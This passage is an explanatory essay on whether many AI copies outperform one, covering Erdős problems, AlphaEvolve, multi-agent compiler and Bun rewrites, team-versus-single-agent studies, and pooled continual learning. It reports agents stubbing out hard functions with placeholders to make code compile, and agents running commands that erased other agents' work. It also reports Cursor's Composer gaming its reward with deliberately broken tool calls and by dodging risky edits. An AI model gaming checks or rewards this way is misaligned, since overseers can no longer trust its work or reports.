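| 126 | Prime factors of sums of pairs | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees that a dense network must contain | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How dense a network can be without containing a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Erdős posed Problem 1 in 1931. No two subsets of the powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have the same sum. Erdős conjectured that no set with this property could be packed much more tightly than the powers of two, and Astra disproved the conjecture.

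Since Astra's ability stayed the same throughout, the three additional solutions favour the scale claim. But longer attempts contributed at least as much as additional attempts did. Every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so the benchmark's limit would have stopped each run before it finished. Astra had already disproved problem 1 during the benchmark run, but it went over the limit because its prices weren't yet public and Epoch AI had metered its spending at Sol's lower prices. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and excluded that solution from the score.

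All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The first two solutions therefore cost about $10,000 each and the other three more than $65,000 each, although some of the money went on solving the same problems again.

Astra made 172 complete attempts at 56 of the remaining problems, two to five on each, and all of them failed. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, 172 failures in a row would happen only about once in 7,000 trials. Astra's average chance on these problems was therefore probably below 2%, and on many of them it may have been close to zero. Across all the problems, success was almost certain on two, possible on three, and rare or absent on the rest. The same unevenness made the formula fail for Gemma-2B.

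Astra also repeated arguments when it solved a problem more than once. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six solutions to problem 74 used three distinct arguments, and that the four solutions to problem 126 also used three. The two solutions to problem 1 were essentially the same. Astra's attempts vary, but ten copies of it produce far fewer than ten independent ideas.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the results page of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the new solutions came from 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which OpenAI published that month. OpenAI claims that they settle 372 of about 4,000 problems tried, but only 127 of the manuscripts have machine-checkable proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026),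 and OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the others (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). Within two months, a newer model had solved many problems that Astra had repeatedly failed on. This points towards the better model, but only tentatively, because OpenAI hasn't published a list of its failures and didn't work under Epoch AI's limits.

### Many agents on many easier problems

Repeated attempts look more useful when spread over many problems. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao noted that AI systems working alone suit the "long tail" of obscure problems, which often have straightforward solutions that nobody has looked for. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports his estimate that the tools of the time could solve only 1–2% of the open Erdős problems with minimal human help. Later models have exceeded that figure, but his point about the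 long tail still applies.

Left to Solve, a volunteer project that an engineering student in France launched on 26 November 2026, applies this kind of search to tens of thousands of open problems. People assign their own AI agents to the problems through its website, which reported 2,616 solutions within days, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. Many of the solutions concern minor conjectures about number sequences. Some are valid proofs of the wrong statement, because whoever translated the question into Lean made a mistake. Lean accepts these proofs, so people have to catch the errors afterwards. With thousands of submissions, this human checking could become the slowest part of the process.

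No single mathematician could work through so many questions in a weekend, so the project is a clear success for scale in speed and breadth. It is much less certain that it can solve the problems on Bloom's list. If the agents' chance of solving one of them is close to zero, adding hundreds more agents will change little.

### Attempts that build on one another

The formula treats attempts as independent, but a system can also use the results of earlier attempts in later ones. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, does this with computer programs that construct candidate solutions. A language model proposes changes to some of the best programs found so far. An automatic evaluator scores the new programs, and those with high scores go into a shared store for use in later rounds. The system runs many of these proposals in parallel. Like the tree search in Go programs, it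 spends most of its effort on the options that look promising.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard approach, which is based on a method from 1969. DeepMind reported that on more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

DeepMind also tested weakened versions of the system. The results were clearly worse when the language model started from the same initial program every time, so that no attempt could build on another. They were also worse when a smaller language model made all the proposals. In Henrich's terms, the system benefited both from accumulated ideas and from the ability of the individuals adding to them.

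More elaborate software doesn't always help. Adamczewski and Bloom note that on a different set of 492 open conjectures, an agent that could delegate work to sub-agents and search a library of papers was no more accurate than a simple agent.

AlphaEvolve also needs problems where an evaluator can score each candidate, for example by its number of multiplications, so that a small improvement is visible and the next round can start from it. Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, and Lean rejects an almost complete proof just as it rejects a hopeless one. A later attempt could reuse any intermediate results proved in an earlier one, but no score would show which of them lead towards a solution.

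## Software projects built by many agents at once

Partial progress is easier to see in software than in a proof. A program that passes 900 of its 1,000 tests is measurably closer to working than one that passes 800. A developer can therefore divide one program among many agents, which are language models that use tools and act repeatedly towards a goal, and have each agent fix a different failure. Because each agent does part of the job, whereas repeated attempts at a theorem all aim at the same target, the gain from using many agents depends on how well the job divides.

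Amdahl's law, a standard formula from computer engineering, sets an upper limit on that gain. If N agents can divide a share p of the work equally, and the rest has to happen in sequence,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

By Amdahl's law, 16 agents work about nine times as fast as one if 95% of the work can be done in parallel. If only 50% can, they work less than twice as fast, and adding more agents would never double the speed. The formula leaves out the time agents spend coordinating, so real teams do worse.

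### A C compiler from 16 agents

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In February 2026, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which describes how sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the language C without internet access. Over two weeks and almost 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

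The agents had no manager and couldn't send each other messages. Each one followed the same routine:

1. It claimed a task by writing a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software, which records and combines everyone's changes, forced the second to choose another.
2. It did the work, merged the other agents' changes with its own, uploaded the result and released the task.
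3. A new session then started with no memory of the last one, and read the notes that earlier sessions had left.

Carlini also gave some agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design. He spent most of his own effort on the tests, because agents with a faulty test would solve the wrong problem.

The agents could easily divide the work while they had many separate tests to fix, but not when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. The share of the work that could be done in parallel, p in Amdahl's formula, had fallen to about zero, so 16 agents achieved little more than one would have.

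Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the problem was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and the test could narrow it down further. Agents could then find and fix different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those pairs required another technique.

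The compiler can build Linux for three families of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But it generates less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisation switched off. It also relies on GCC for part of Linux's start-up code on PCs, because its own version exceeds 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Carlini tried hard to fix several such defects but only partly succeeded, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

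Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). Lattner concluded that automating coding makes design and stewardship more important.

### Moving Bun to a new language in 11 days

Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that requires programmers to manage memory by hand. Mistakes in managing memory caused leaks and crashes, many of which the Rust language would prevent. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated all 535,496 lines into Rust between 3 and 14 May. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so both had an interest in a good result.

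Sumner used about 50 workflows, each a programmed loop that hands out tasks to agents. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each. For most tasks, one agent wrote the code, two reviewed it and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. The work went through four stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. Agents also worked out when the program could safely release each piece of memory.
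2. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. At this point none of the new code worked.
3. The Rust compiler then reported about 16,000 errors. The 64 agents divided them up by section of the program and fixed them in about 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*
4. Agents worked through failing tests until the full suite passed on six platforms. In the two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

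On Linux the suite contains 60,624 tests, which make almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner says the agents didn't skip or delete any tests. He monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days, rewrote their instructions when agents went wrong, and read much of the new code side by side with the old before accepting it.

The project cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that it would have taken three engineers a year, which works out to $55,000 per engineer-year. He adds that his company would never have spent a year on it, so the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the Zig version.

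The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and broke), and the team has fixed them all. The new version also fixes 128 older bugs. After building the same small project 2,000 times, the old version of Bun was using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609. Willison found good evidence that his own installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, already ran on the Rust version. Anthropic also reports, in a guide to such migrations, that individual developers there moved ten code packages to new languages in a month, although a company describing its own product is unlikely to dwell on failed attempts.

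### Why the work divided

| | C compiler | Bun |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | 16 | 64 at the peak |
| Time | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
| Code produced | 100,000 lines | About 1 million lines |
| One agent's task | A failing test, or a group of files | A source file, a batch of errors or a failing test |
| Existing program | GCC, for checking results | The Zig version, for copying |
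| Human role | Wrote the tests and reorganised the work | Planned, monitored, corrected instructions, approved the result |

From the first day, the Bun project had a large test suite, files that could be worked on separately, and a working original. The compiler project had good tests too, but it stalled on the kernel until Carlini used GCC to break one huge task into small ones. In both projects, an existing program defined the correct behaviour, so agents rarely had to decide it themselves or agree on it with each other.

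Most new software lacks these conditions. Someone has to decide what the program should do, and no earlier version exists to check it against. The agents also inherited five years of human design decisions from Bun's original code. The 11 days show how fast agents can translate a program but are weak evidence of how fast they could design one.

In both projects, a person also noticed when parallel work had stopped working and found a better way to divide it. Copies of a model did the tasks, but one experienced engineer supplied much of the judgement about how to use them.

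### Did earlier models fail at the same project?

Carlini had given every model in the Claude 4 series the compiler project. The earliest Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real-world program. Opus 4.6 produced one that compiled Linux, but then stopped making reliable progress.

This pattern suggests that a team needs a minimum level of individual ability, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose each change an agent makes repairs one fault with probability a and causes a new one with probability b. A team that makes n changes then removes, on average,

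n × (a − b) faults

Adding agents finishes a project sooner if a is larger than b, but does more damage if b is larger. Good tests lower b by blocking changes that break something, and Carlini added such checks when changes started breaking things late in the project. But b tends to rise as a program grows and its parts depend more on each other. Progress stops once b reaches a, and a stronger model can carry a project further before that happens.

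The comparison between models isn't controlled. Carlini doesn't report how many agents he ran with the earlier models or how much he spent on them, and his set-up may have improved between attempts. Sumner doesn't report trying to port Bun with an older model, though he expected even the new one to fail.

### Teams against a single agent

Neither project tested what one agent could have done with the same budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made that comparison on shorter tasks. The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested nine models on six sets of tasks, giving single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and total amount of reasoning. They tried four kinds of team:

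- Independent agents worked alone, and the system joined their answers together without checking them.
- Centralised teams had a lead agent that assigned work and checked the results.
- Decentralised teams debated until they agreed.
- Hybrid teams had a lead agent and also let the other agents talk to each other.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
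| Web research | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

Across all the tasks tested, teams did 0.3% worse on average than one agent. The financial tasks suited teams because one agent could read company filings while another read the news. In the Minecraft tasks, an agent had to look up a recipe, arrange the ingredients and make the object, with each step depending on the last. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to check the ingredients, which every agent could already see.

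Extra agents also tended to worsen results once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. That threshold is approximate because it is based on only six sets of tasks, and the statistical evidence for it weakened when the researchers accounted for this. The software results are weaker still because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 repairs, so a difference of one or two percentage points means little.

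These results don't contradict those of the two large projects. Kim and colleagues allowed about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per task, while Bun's agents wrote 690 million tokens in total. A repair that fits comfortably within one session involves little work that a team could divide. Bun's original code is more than five million tokens long, at roughly ten tokens a line, so a single agent would have had to read and rewrite it piece by piece.

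### How much of the gain is extra computing?

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports a much larger benefit. A team of several copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, led by Claude Opus 4, outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. When asked to list the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500, the team split up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

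But the team also did far more work. Anthropic says a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised that to 95%.

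The choice of model still mattered a good deal. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 produced a larger improvement than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

Studies in 2026 tried to separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of extra computing. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave four models questions that require combining several facts. With 500 thinking tokens, one agent answered 39.0% correctly on average, compared with 38.0% for the best kind of team. At every token budget but the smallest, one agent was the best or statistically tied with the best. With only 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, debating teams answered 37% correctly, compared with 29% for one agent.

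Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. Let C be everything one agent knows about a question, M the messages it would send to teammates, and Y the correct answer. The messages derive entirely from C, so

information about Y in M ≤ information about Y in C

A perfect reasoner with all of the context C therefore can't gain by passing it through messages, and may lose information. Real models use long or cluttered text badly, though, and Tran and Kiela expect teams of agents to catch up with a single agent as it gets worse at using its context. Working on a large codebase puts an agent in that situation.

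Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine published studies, which overlap with the two just described. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than a single model that could also make several attempts or use an equal budget. In one of the studies, a single answer was correct 67.0% of the time. A vote among five agents' first answers raised this to 74.7%, but accuracy fell to 71.5% after the agents debated.

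Debate can make a good group worse because agents talk each other out of correct answers. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer corrects it with probability a, and one with a right answer abandons it with probability b. Accuracy falls if it starts above

a / (a + b)

Suppose that in each round of debate, 30% of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and 10% of the agents with the right answer switch to a wrong one. Debate then raises the group's accuracy only if fewer than 75% of the agents start with the right answer. A group that starts at 80% drops to 78% after one round. Stronger agents start with higher accuracy, so they gain less from debate unless they are also harder to mislead.

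These studies cover agents that mostly reason about information they already have. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's proof that copies with the same information can't add to it by talking to each other assumes that no new evidence arrives from outside. A programming agent gets new evidence every time it runs a test. When one of Bun's agents fixed a failure and saved the change, the others received something new, as working code instead of an argument.

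Agents that hold different evidence still need to be able to combine it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each copy of an openly available model a different part of the information needed for a four-way choice. After debating, the copies did worse than random guessing. This result from a single model is weak evidence about the best ones, but it is another sign that sharing helps only agents that can use what they receive, as with the apes.

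### What coordination costs

If every agent in a team talks to every other, the number of pairs is N(N − 1)/2, which is 120 for 16 agents and 2,016 for 64. Kim and colleagues found that the number of reasoning turns, T, rose faster than team size:

T = 2.72 × (N + 0.5)^1.724

A single agent needed about 7 turns, and the formula fitted by Kim and colleagues predicts 157 for a team of ten. If the team had to share 4,800 tokens, each turn would get about 31, compared with about 670 for the single agent. The formula was fitted to systems of one to four agents, so the figure for ten extrapolates far beyond the data.

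*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its title from Frederick Brooks's 1975 book, in which he argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. In the paper's tests on building web applications, token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose again in larger ones.

Carlini and Sumner ran larger teams mostly by having agents communicate through the shared code, task files and written guides. An agent could benefit from 63 others without exchanging messages with any of them. Their edits could still conflict. Two minutes into Bun's main translation run, several agents began using commands that hid or erased the others' unsaved work. Sumner banned the commands and divided the agents among four copies of the project, because a separate copy for each agent would have filled the disk.

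Mistakes can also spread from one agent's work to the next. Kim and colleagues estimated from their logs that errors caused 17.2 times as much trouble in independent teams as with a single agent, and 4.4 times as much in centralised teams, where the lead agent could catch them. These multiples exaggerate the damage to the final result, since teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent.

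### Copies with the same blind spots

A second reviewer is most useful when the two reviewers miss different things. If each misses a share m of all faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses,

share that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, two reviewers whose misses are independent will both miss 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they will both miss 5.5%, and if they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing. Copies of one model share their training and weights, so the correlation between their misses is probably well above zero.

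Sumner's reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code, but they had different information and instructions, which should make their errors less correlated with the author's. They caught faults in code that looked plausible and compiled cleanly. In one case, the new code freed memory that another part of the program was still using.

Most of the 19 regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs an instruction placed inside one kind of check, while the Rust equivalent leaves it out of the released program. An author and two reviewers could all mistake such a line for a faithful translation and approve it. That may have happened here, but the test suite also missed these faults, and nobody knows how many of them human reviewers would have caught.

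The evidence so far that using different models is a remedy is poor. When Kim and colleagues mixed models on the web-research tasks, centralised teams did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams using only the stronger model. Decentralised teams gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members.

Shared habits are at least easy to correct in all copies at once. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, agents began replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders and writing long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the agents stopped within a few hours.

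## Deployed copies that learn on the job and pool what they learn

Sumner corrected Bun's agents by giving them an instruction. This didn't change the model's weights, so copies working on other projects learned nothing from it. Human employees would have remembered the lesson and taken it to their next job.

Continual learning is learning that goes on after deployment and lasts beyond one session. Current language models do very little of it. If a model could learn this way and its copies shared what they learned, a company could place copies in thousands of different jobs and end up with one system that could do them all. This is the strongest form of the scale claim, because no person or organisation can combine experience like that.

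### Patel's automated firm

In his 2025 essay on automated firms, Patel describes what a company could do if all its workers and managers were AI systems. It could copy its best workers. Google, for example, might have a million engineers with the skill, judgement and unwritten knowledge of Jeff Dean, one of its most admired programmers. The company would spread the cost of training over every copy, so it would be worth giving each one decades' worth of expertise. It could also copy whole teams that had worked well together.

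Management would change even more. Copies of one AI chief executive could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and answer every customer. Patel calls the central model "mega-Sundar", after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. It would send out specialised copies and absorb what they learned through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to its weights. Patel thinks a company might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for this one model, because its decisions would matter so much.

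The specialised copies would come from distillation, which means training a model to imitate another, usually larger model. Patel expects them to differ in their skills but share most of their factual knowledge, since facts take up little space. He says a model with 7 billion parameters already knows more about both particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert.

Automation could also make it possible to copy whole firms. Gwern asks why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market, and answers that they consist of people, who can't be copied. The owner of an automated firm could copy all of it, including its working habits, and then make more copies of the versions that earned the most. Patel accepts Gwern's point that the market would still have to measure success, because a large firm that judges itself by its own plans can lose touch with its customers.

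Patel is 25% confident in this picture, but he assumes the hardest step, which is an AI that can learn a job as a person does. He also expects almost no miscommunication between copies but offers no evidence for this. Copying one manager 30,000 times would stop managers from pursuing conflicting goals, but it would also remove most of the disagreement that exposes a bad plan.

### A student instead of a finished expert

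In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that people lack most of the knowledge needed for most jobs and rely on continual learning instead. He would therefore expect to deploy something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student that knows little and learns to be a programmer or a doctor by working as one.

Patel added that the copies could merge what they learned. Sutskever agreed that wide deployment would probably bring rapid economic growth, but said its speed was hard to predict because the world is large and its parts change at different rates. He expects AI companies to specialise. If one spent heavily on learning litigation, for example, rivals would not want to pay to learn it all again. Patel replied that a company with an AI that can learn like this could assign a copy to every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said he had a strong intuition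 that events wouldn't go that way.

When asked about running many copies of himself, Sutskever predicted diminishing returns, arguing that people who think differently are more useful than people who think alike. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away.

Patel developed the pooling idea a week later in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He passes on a suggestion from the AI researcher Beren Millidge that agents could do jobs, then bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would train on it in batches. Patel expects this kind of continual learning to be the main source of progress once AI reaches human level.

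Patel doesn't expect continual learning to arrive suddenly. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model could learn from examples in its prompt, and developers are still improving that ability. He thinks companies will release early forms of continual learning soon but may take another 5 to 10 years to reach the human level, and that rivals will quickly copy each advance. He also expects each additional copy to bring less benefit. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed.

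The formula for repeated attempts at a mathematics problem supports him. A thousand copies are almost certain to meet a situation that comes up in one deployment in a hundred, but even a million copies have only a 63% chance of meeting one that comes up in one deployment in a million. Extra copies mainly add increasingly rare cases. Those cases matter a great deal for a fleet of cars, where rare events kill people, but probably much less for a consultant.

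### Skills that only a few copies need

Patel illustrates the need for a better learner with a conversation he heard at a dinner. A biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel argues that no laboratory would pay to train a model on its own way of preparing slides, then pay again for the next small task. Most jobs involve many such skills, and a person picks up each one from a few corrections.

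Pooling works badly for these skills because so few copies practise them. Patel guesses that a new employee at Sutskever's company becomes productive after about six months. A learner that needed 1,000 times as much experience would need 500 years of it. Working at human speed, 10,000 copies that all needed the same skill could gather that experience in 18 days, but ten copies in one laboratory would need 50 years. Ten copies that learned as well as a person would need only 18 days. These are best cases, since they assume that the copies never repeat one another's experience and that nothing has to happen in sequence.

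For pooling to have the effect Patel and Sutskever describe, each copy must therefore already learn nearly as well as a human. With today's sample efficiency, pooling mainly helps with skills common to many workplaces, such as using a web browser. Patel agrees that developers should build those skills into every copy once.

Some people think the missing ability is closer than Patel does. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, by the blogger Zvi, collects several replies to an earlier essay in which Patel made a similar case. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. He thinks AI systems judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each adjustment, but that these differences are of degree and are shrinking. He also thinks most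 useful tasks expose other weaknesses first, such as general confusion.

### Ways to combine what copies learn

The most established method is to retrain a central model on logs of what the copies did, as car companies do with data from their fleets. But the model can't learn from what the logs leave out. For example, a customer who rewrites a paragraph may never say why, and the reason could be more useful than the correction. Training on new material can also damage older skills, because the same weights store both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and usually limit it by mixing old training data with the new.

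A developer could instead let each copy change its own weights on the job and then merge them. Suppose that ten copies start from the same weights and learn ten different jobs. A simple rule for merging them is

merged weights = old weights + λ × (change₁ + change₂ + … + change₁₀)

With λ = 1/10, this is the average Hinton describes. But a change made by only one copy shrinks to a tenth of its size, which may be too small to preserve the skill. Setting λ = 1 keeps every change at full size, but the changes can then interfere with each other. If legal work requires some weight to rise by 3 and accounting requires the same weight to fall by 2, the merged weight rises by 1, which suits neither job. Ordinary training mostly avoids this problem because the copies merge after every small step. After months of separate work, the same weight may serve different purposes in different copies, in which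 case averaging its values no longer makes sense.

Copies can also share written notes, as Carlini's agents did. A single event can produce a useful note, models of any design can read it, and people can check it for mistakes. But notes leave out whatever is hard to put into words. In the essay Zvi responds to, Patel imagines teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing instructions for the next student. He says that no student would learn to play that way, but that users have no other way to teach a language model.

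Zvi replies that a model has advantages the saxophone student lacks. It can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, look up far more and write its own software tools, and a user can try different instructions on it from exactly the same starting state. Patel complains that Claude Code sometimes reverses an improvement he made with it, because its summary of the session left out the reason. Zvi suggests writing the reason beside the code, as human programmers do. His reply is convincing for facts, preferences and procedures, but weaker for skills like recognising a macrophage, where people improve through practice and often can't explain what they learned. Being limited to words may even help. Patel's essay on firms suggests that short messages would force AI workers to compress what they know into real insights.

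Finally, a developer can use distillation to train one model on the outputs of several specialists, even if their weights and designs differ. Kim and Kotha's small language model kept most of the benefit of an ensemble in this way, but the models in the ensemble were all trained on the same text. More may be lost when the specialists have learned different jobs. On a podcast page from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, researchers from the programming company Cursor and its partner Fireworks argue that a model's weights have a finite capacity, and that devoting all of it to software engineering makes a model better at that work and cheaper to run. If they are right, a model that combines many specialists must be larger than each of them or lose some of their skill. Distillation also transfers only the behaviour that the training questions bring out, so a specialist's response to a rare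 emergency could easily be lost.

### Ten copies of an eight-year-old

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to pose a question that all these methods raise. Ten copies of a model like an eight-year-old's brain each spend an hour on a different activity, such as reading about trucks, watching a programme about baking or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. Could a developer then combine everything they learned into one model, with no more loss than if a single copy had done all ten activities in turn?

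Byrnes expects machine-learning researchers to say that copies could learn in parallel and merge what they learn, since they routinely train networks in parallel, and biologists to say that they couldn't, since brains never evolved to merge. He is cautiously optimistic that some parallel learning would work if the subjects are different enough and the copies merge and split again often enough. But some things have to be learned in order, such as multiplication before exponentiation, and both long before advanced algebra. He thinks copies could gain thirty years of experience in less than thirty years, but doesn't know how much less.

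A commenter objected that brains are not evidence against merging what copies learn, because animals could not split into copies and so had no reason to evolve an algorithm that allowed merging. More examples also give a less noisy estimate of how a network's weights should change. Byrnes agreed that parallel experience would be useful, and said the open question was whether it would cut thirty years to fifteen, five or two.

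Amdahl's law shows why the answer depends on how much of the learning must happen in sequence. If ten of the thirty years had to happen in sequence and the rest could be divided perfectly, ten copies would need 10 + 20/10 = 12 years, while a million copies would still need just over ten. Many jobs have such sequences because results take time to arrive. A lawyer who tries a new argument at trial may wait a year to find out whether it survives an appeal. OpenAI Five ran into a milder form of this limit when increasing its parallel play sped up its learning by a much smaller factor.

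### Cursor's models and their users

Cursor comes closest to what Patel and Millidge describe. It makes an AI programming tool, which SpaceX bought in 2026 and renamed Grok Build that November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Two of Cursor's models learn from their users.

Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p,

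expected reward of a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. This kind of reinforcement learning needs data from the current version of the model, so the company has to release each new version to users before calculating the next update.

Composer carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar cycle. The company turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, checks that the new version hasn't become worse on its tests, and then releases it.

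| | Tab | Composer |
|---|---|---|
| User data | Over 400 million requests a day | Billions of tokens per update |
| Time per update | 1.5 to 2 hours | About 5 hours |
| Reported improvement | 28% higher acceptance rate, with 21% fewer suggestions | 2.28% more edits kept, 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, 10.3% less delay |

These products show that pooling from deployment works on a large scale, but the gains are modest for so much experience. Judging by Tab's figures, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total for the same amount of programming (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model seems mainly to have learned when not to make a suggestion. That is useful, because bad suggestions are distracting, but it is a small skill to gain from hundreds of millions of requests a day. If one Composer update used two billion tokens, that would be ten times as much language as Patel thinks a person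 takes in by adulthood. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many updates their gains required.

User feedback also refines abilities the model already had. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2 and 2.5 both start from Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Nobody has shown that a model can learn an unfamiliar profession from its users in this way.

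Infrequent updates don't appear to be the main obstacle. In AI 2027, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, companies retrain their models on workplace data every week and later every day. Cursor was already updating Tab several times a day in 2025. In his reply to Patel, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, whereas Patel had said 2032. He expected AI coding systems to speed up the research. If he is right, the decisive advance would still be a better way of learning from each update.

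### When users' reactions mislead the model

Users' responses are an imperfect check on a model's work. Composer's developers at first discarded examples in which the model had called a software tool incorrectly. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed both problems and corrected the rewards. Pooling makes such mistakes more serious because the next update gives every user a model with the same bad habit.

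GitHub had a similar problem with Copilot, which also suggests code. It originally trained Copilot to maximise the acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a later model, which the company also trained on how much of the accepted code stayed in the program. Users accepted and kept 20% more characters with this model.

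Programming gives unusually quick feedback, and most Composer users react within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer without supervision, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a finished result. The results of a business strategy or a medical treatment might take years to appear, and then nobody could be sure which decision caused them.

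Companies are also building shared memory for agents. Cursor has released a beta version of Projects, in which a coordinating agent hands tasks to thousands of others and keeps a common record over months of work, according to *Cursor lance Projects en version bêta*. The announcement includes no measurement of how much the shared record helps.

### Reed's objection: the data doesn't exist yet

A different argument puts the main limit outside the learner. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems confined to a data centre can't become superhuman at most jobs, however efficiently they learn. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed's reasoning runs as follows:

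1. Systems become good at what they practise.
2. For most jobs, developers have nothing suitable to practise on. The internet contains millions of actual programs, but mostly descriptions of other work and advice about it. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.
3. Sample efficiency only increases what a learner gets from its data, so it can't help where there is none.
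4. Simulation can't supply the missing data. Systems in a data centre can't tell whether success in a simulation would carry over to the real world. Some of the necessary information, such as which product customers will choose, doesn't exist until somebody makes them an offer.
5. The data will therefore arrive only as AI systems go to work in the economy.

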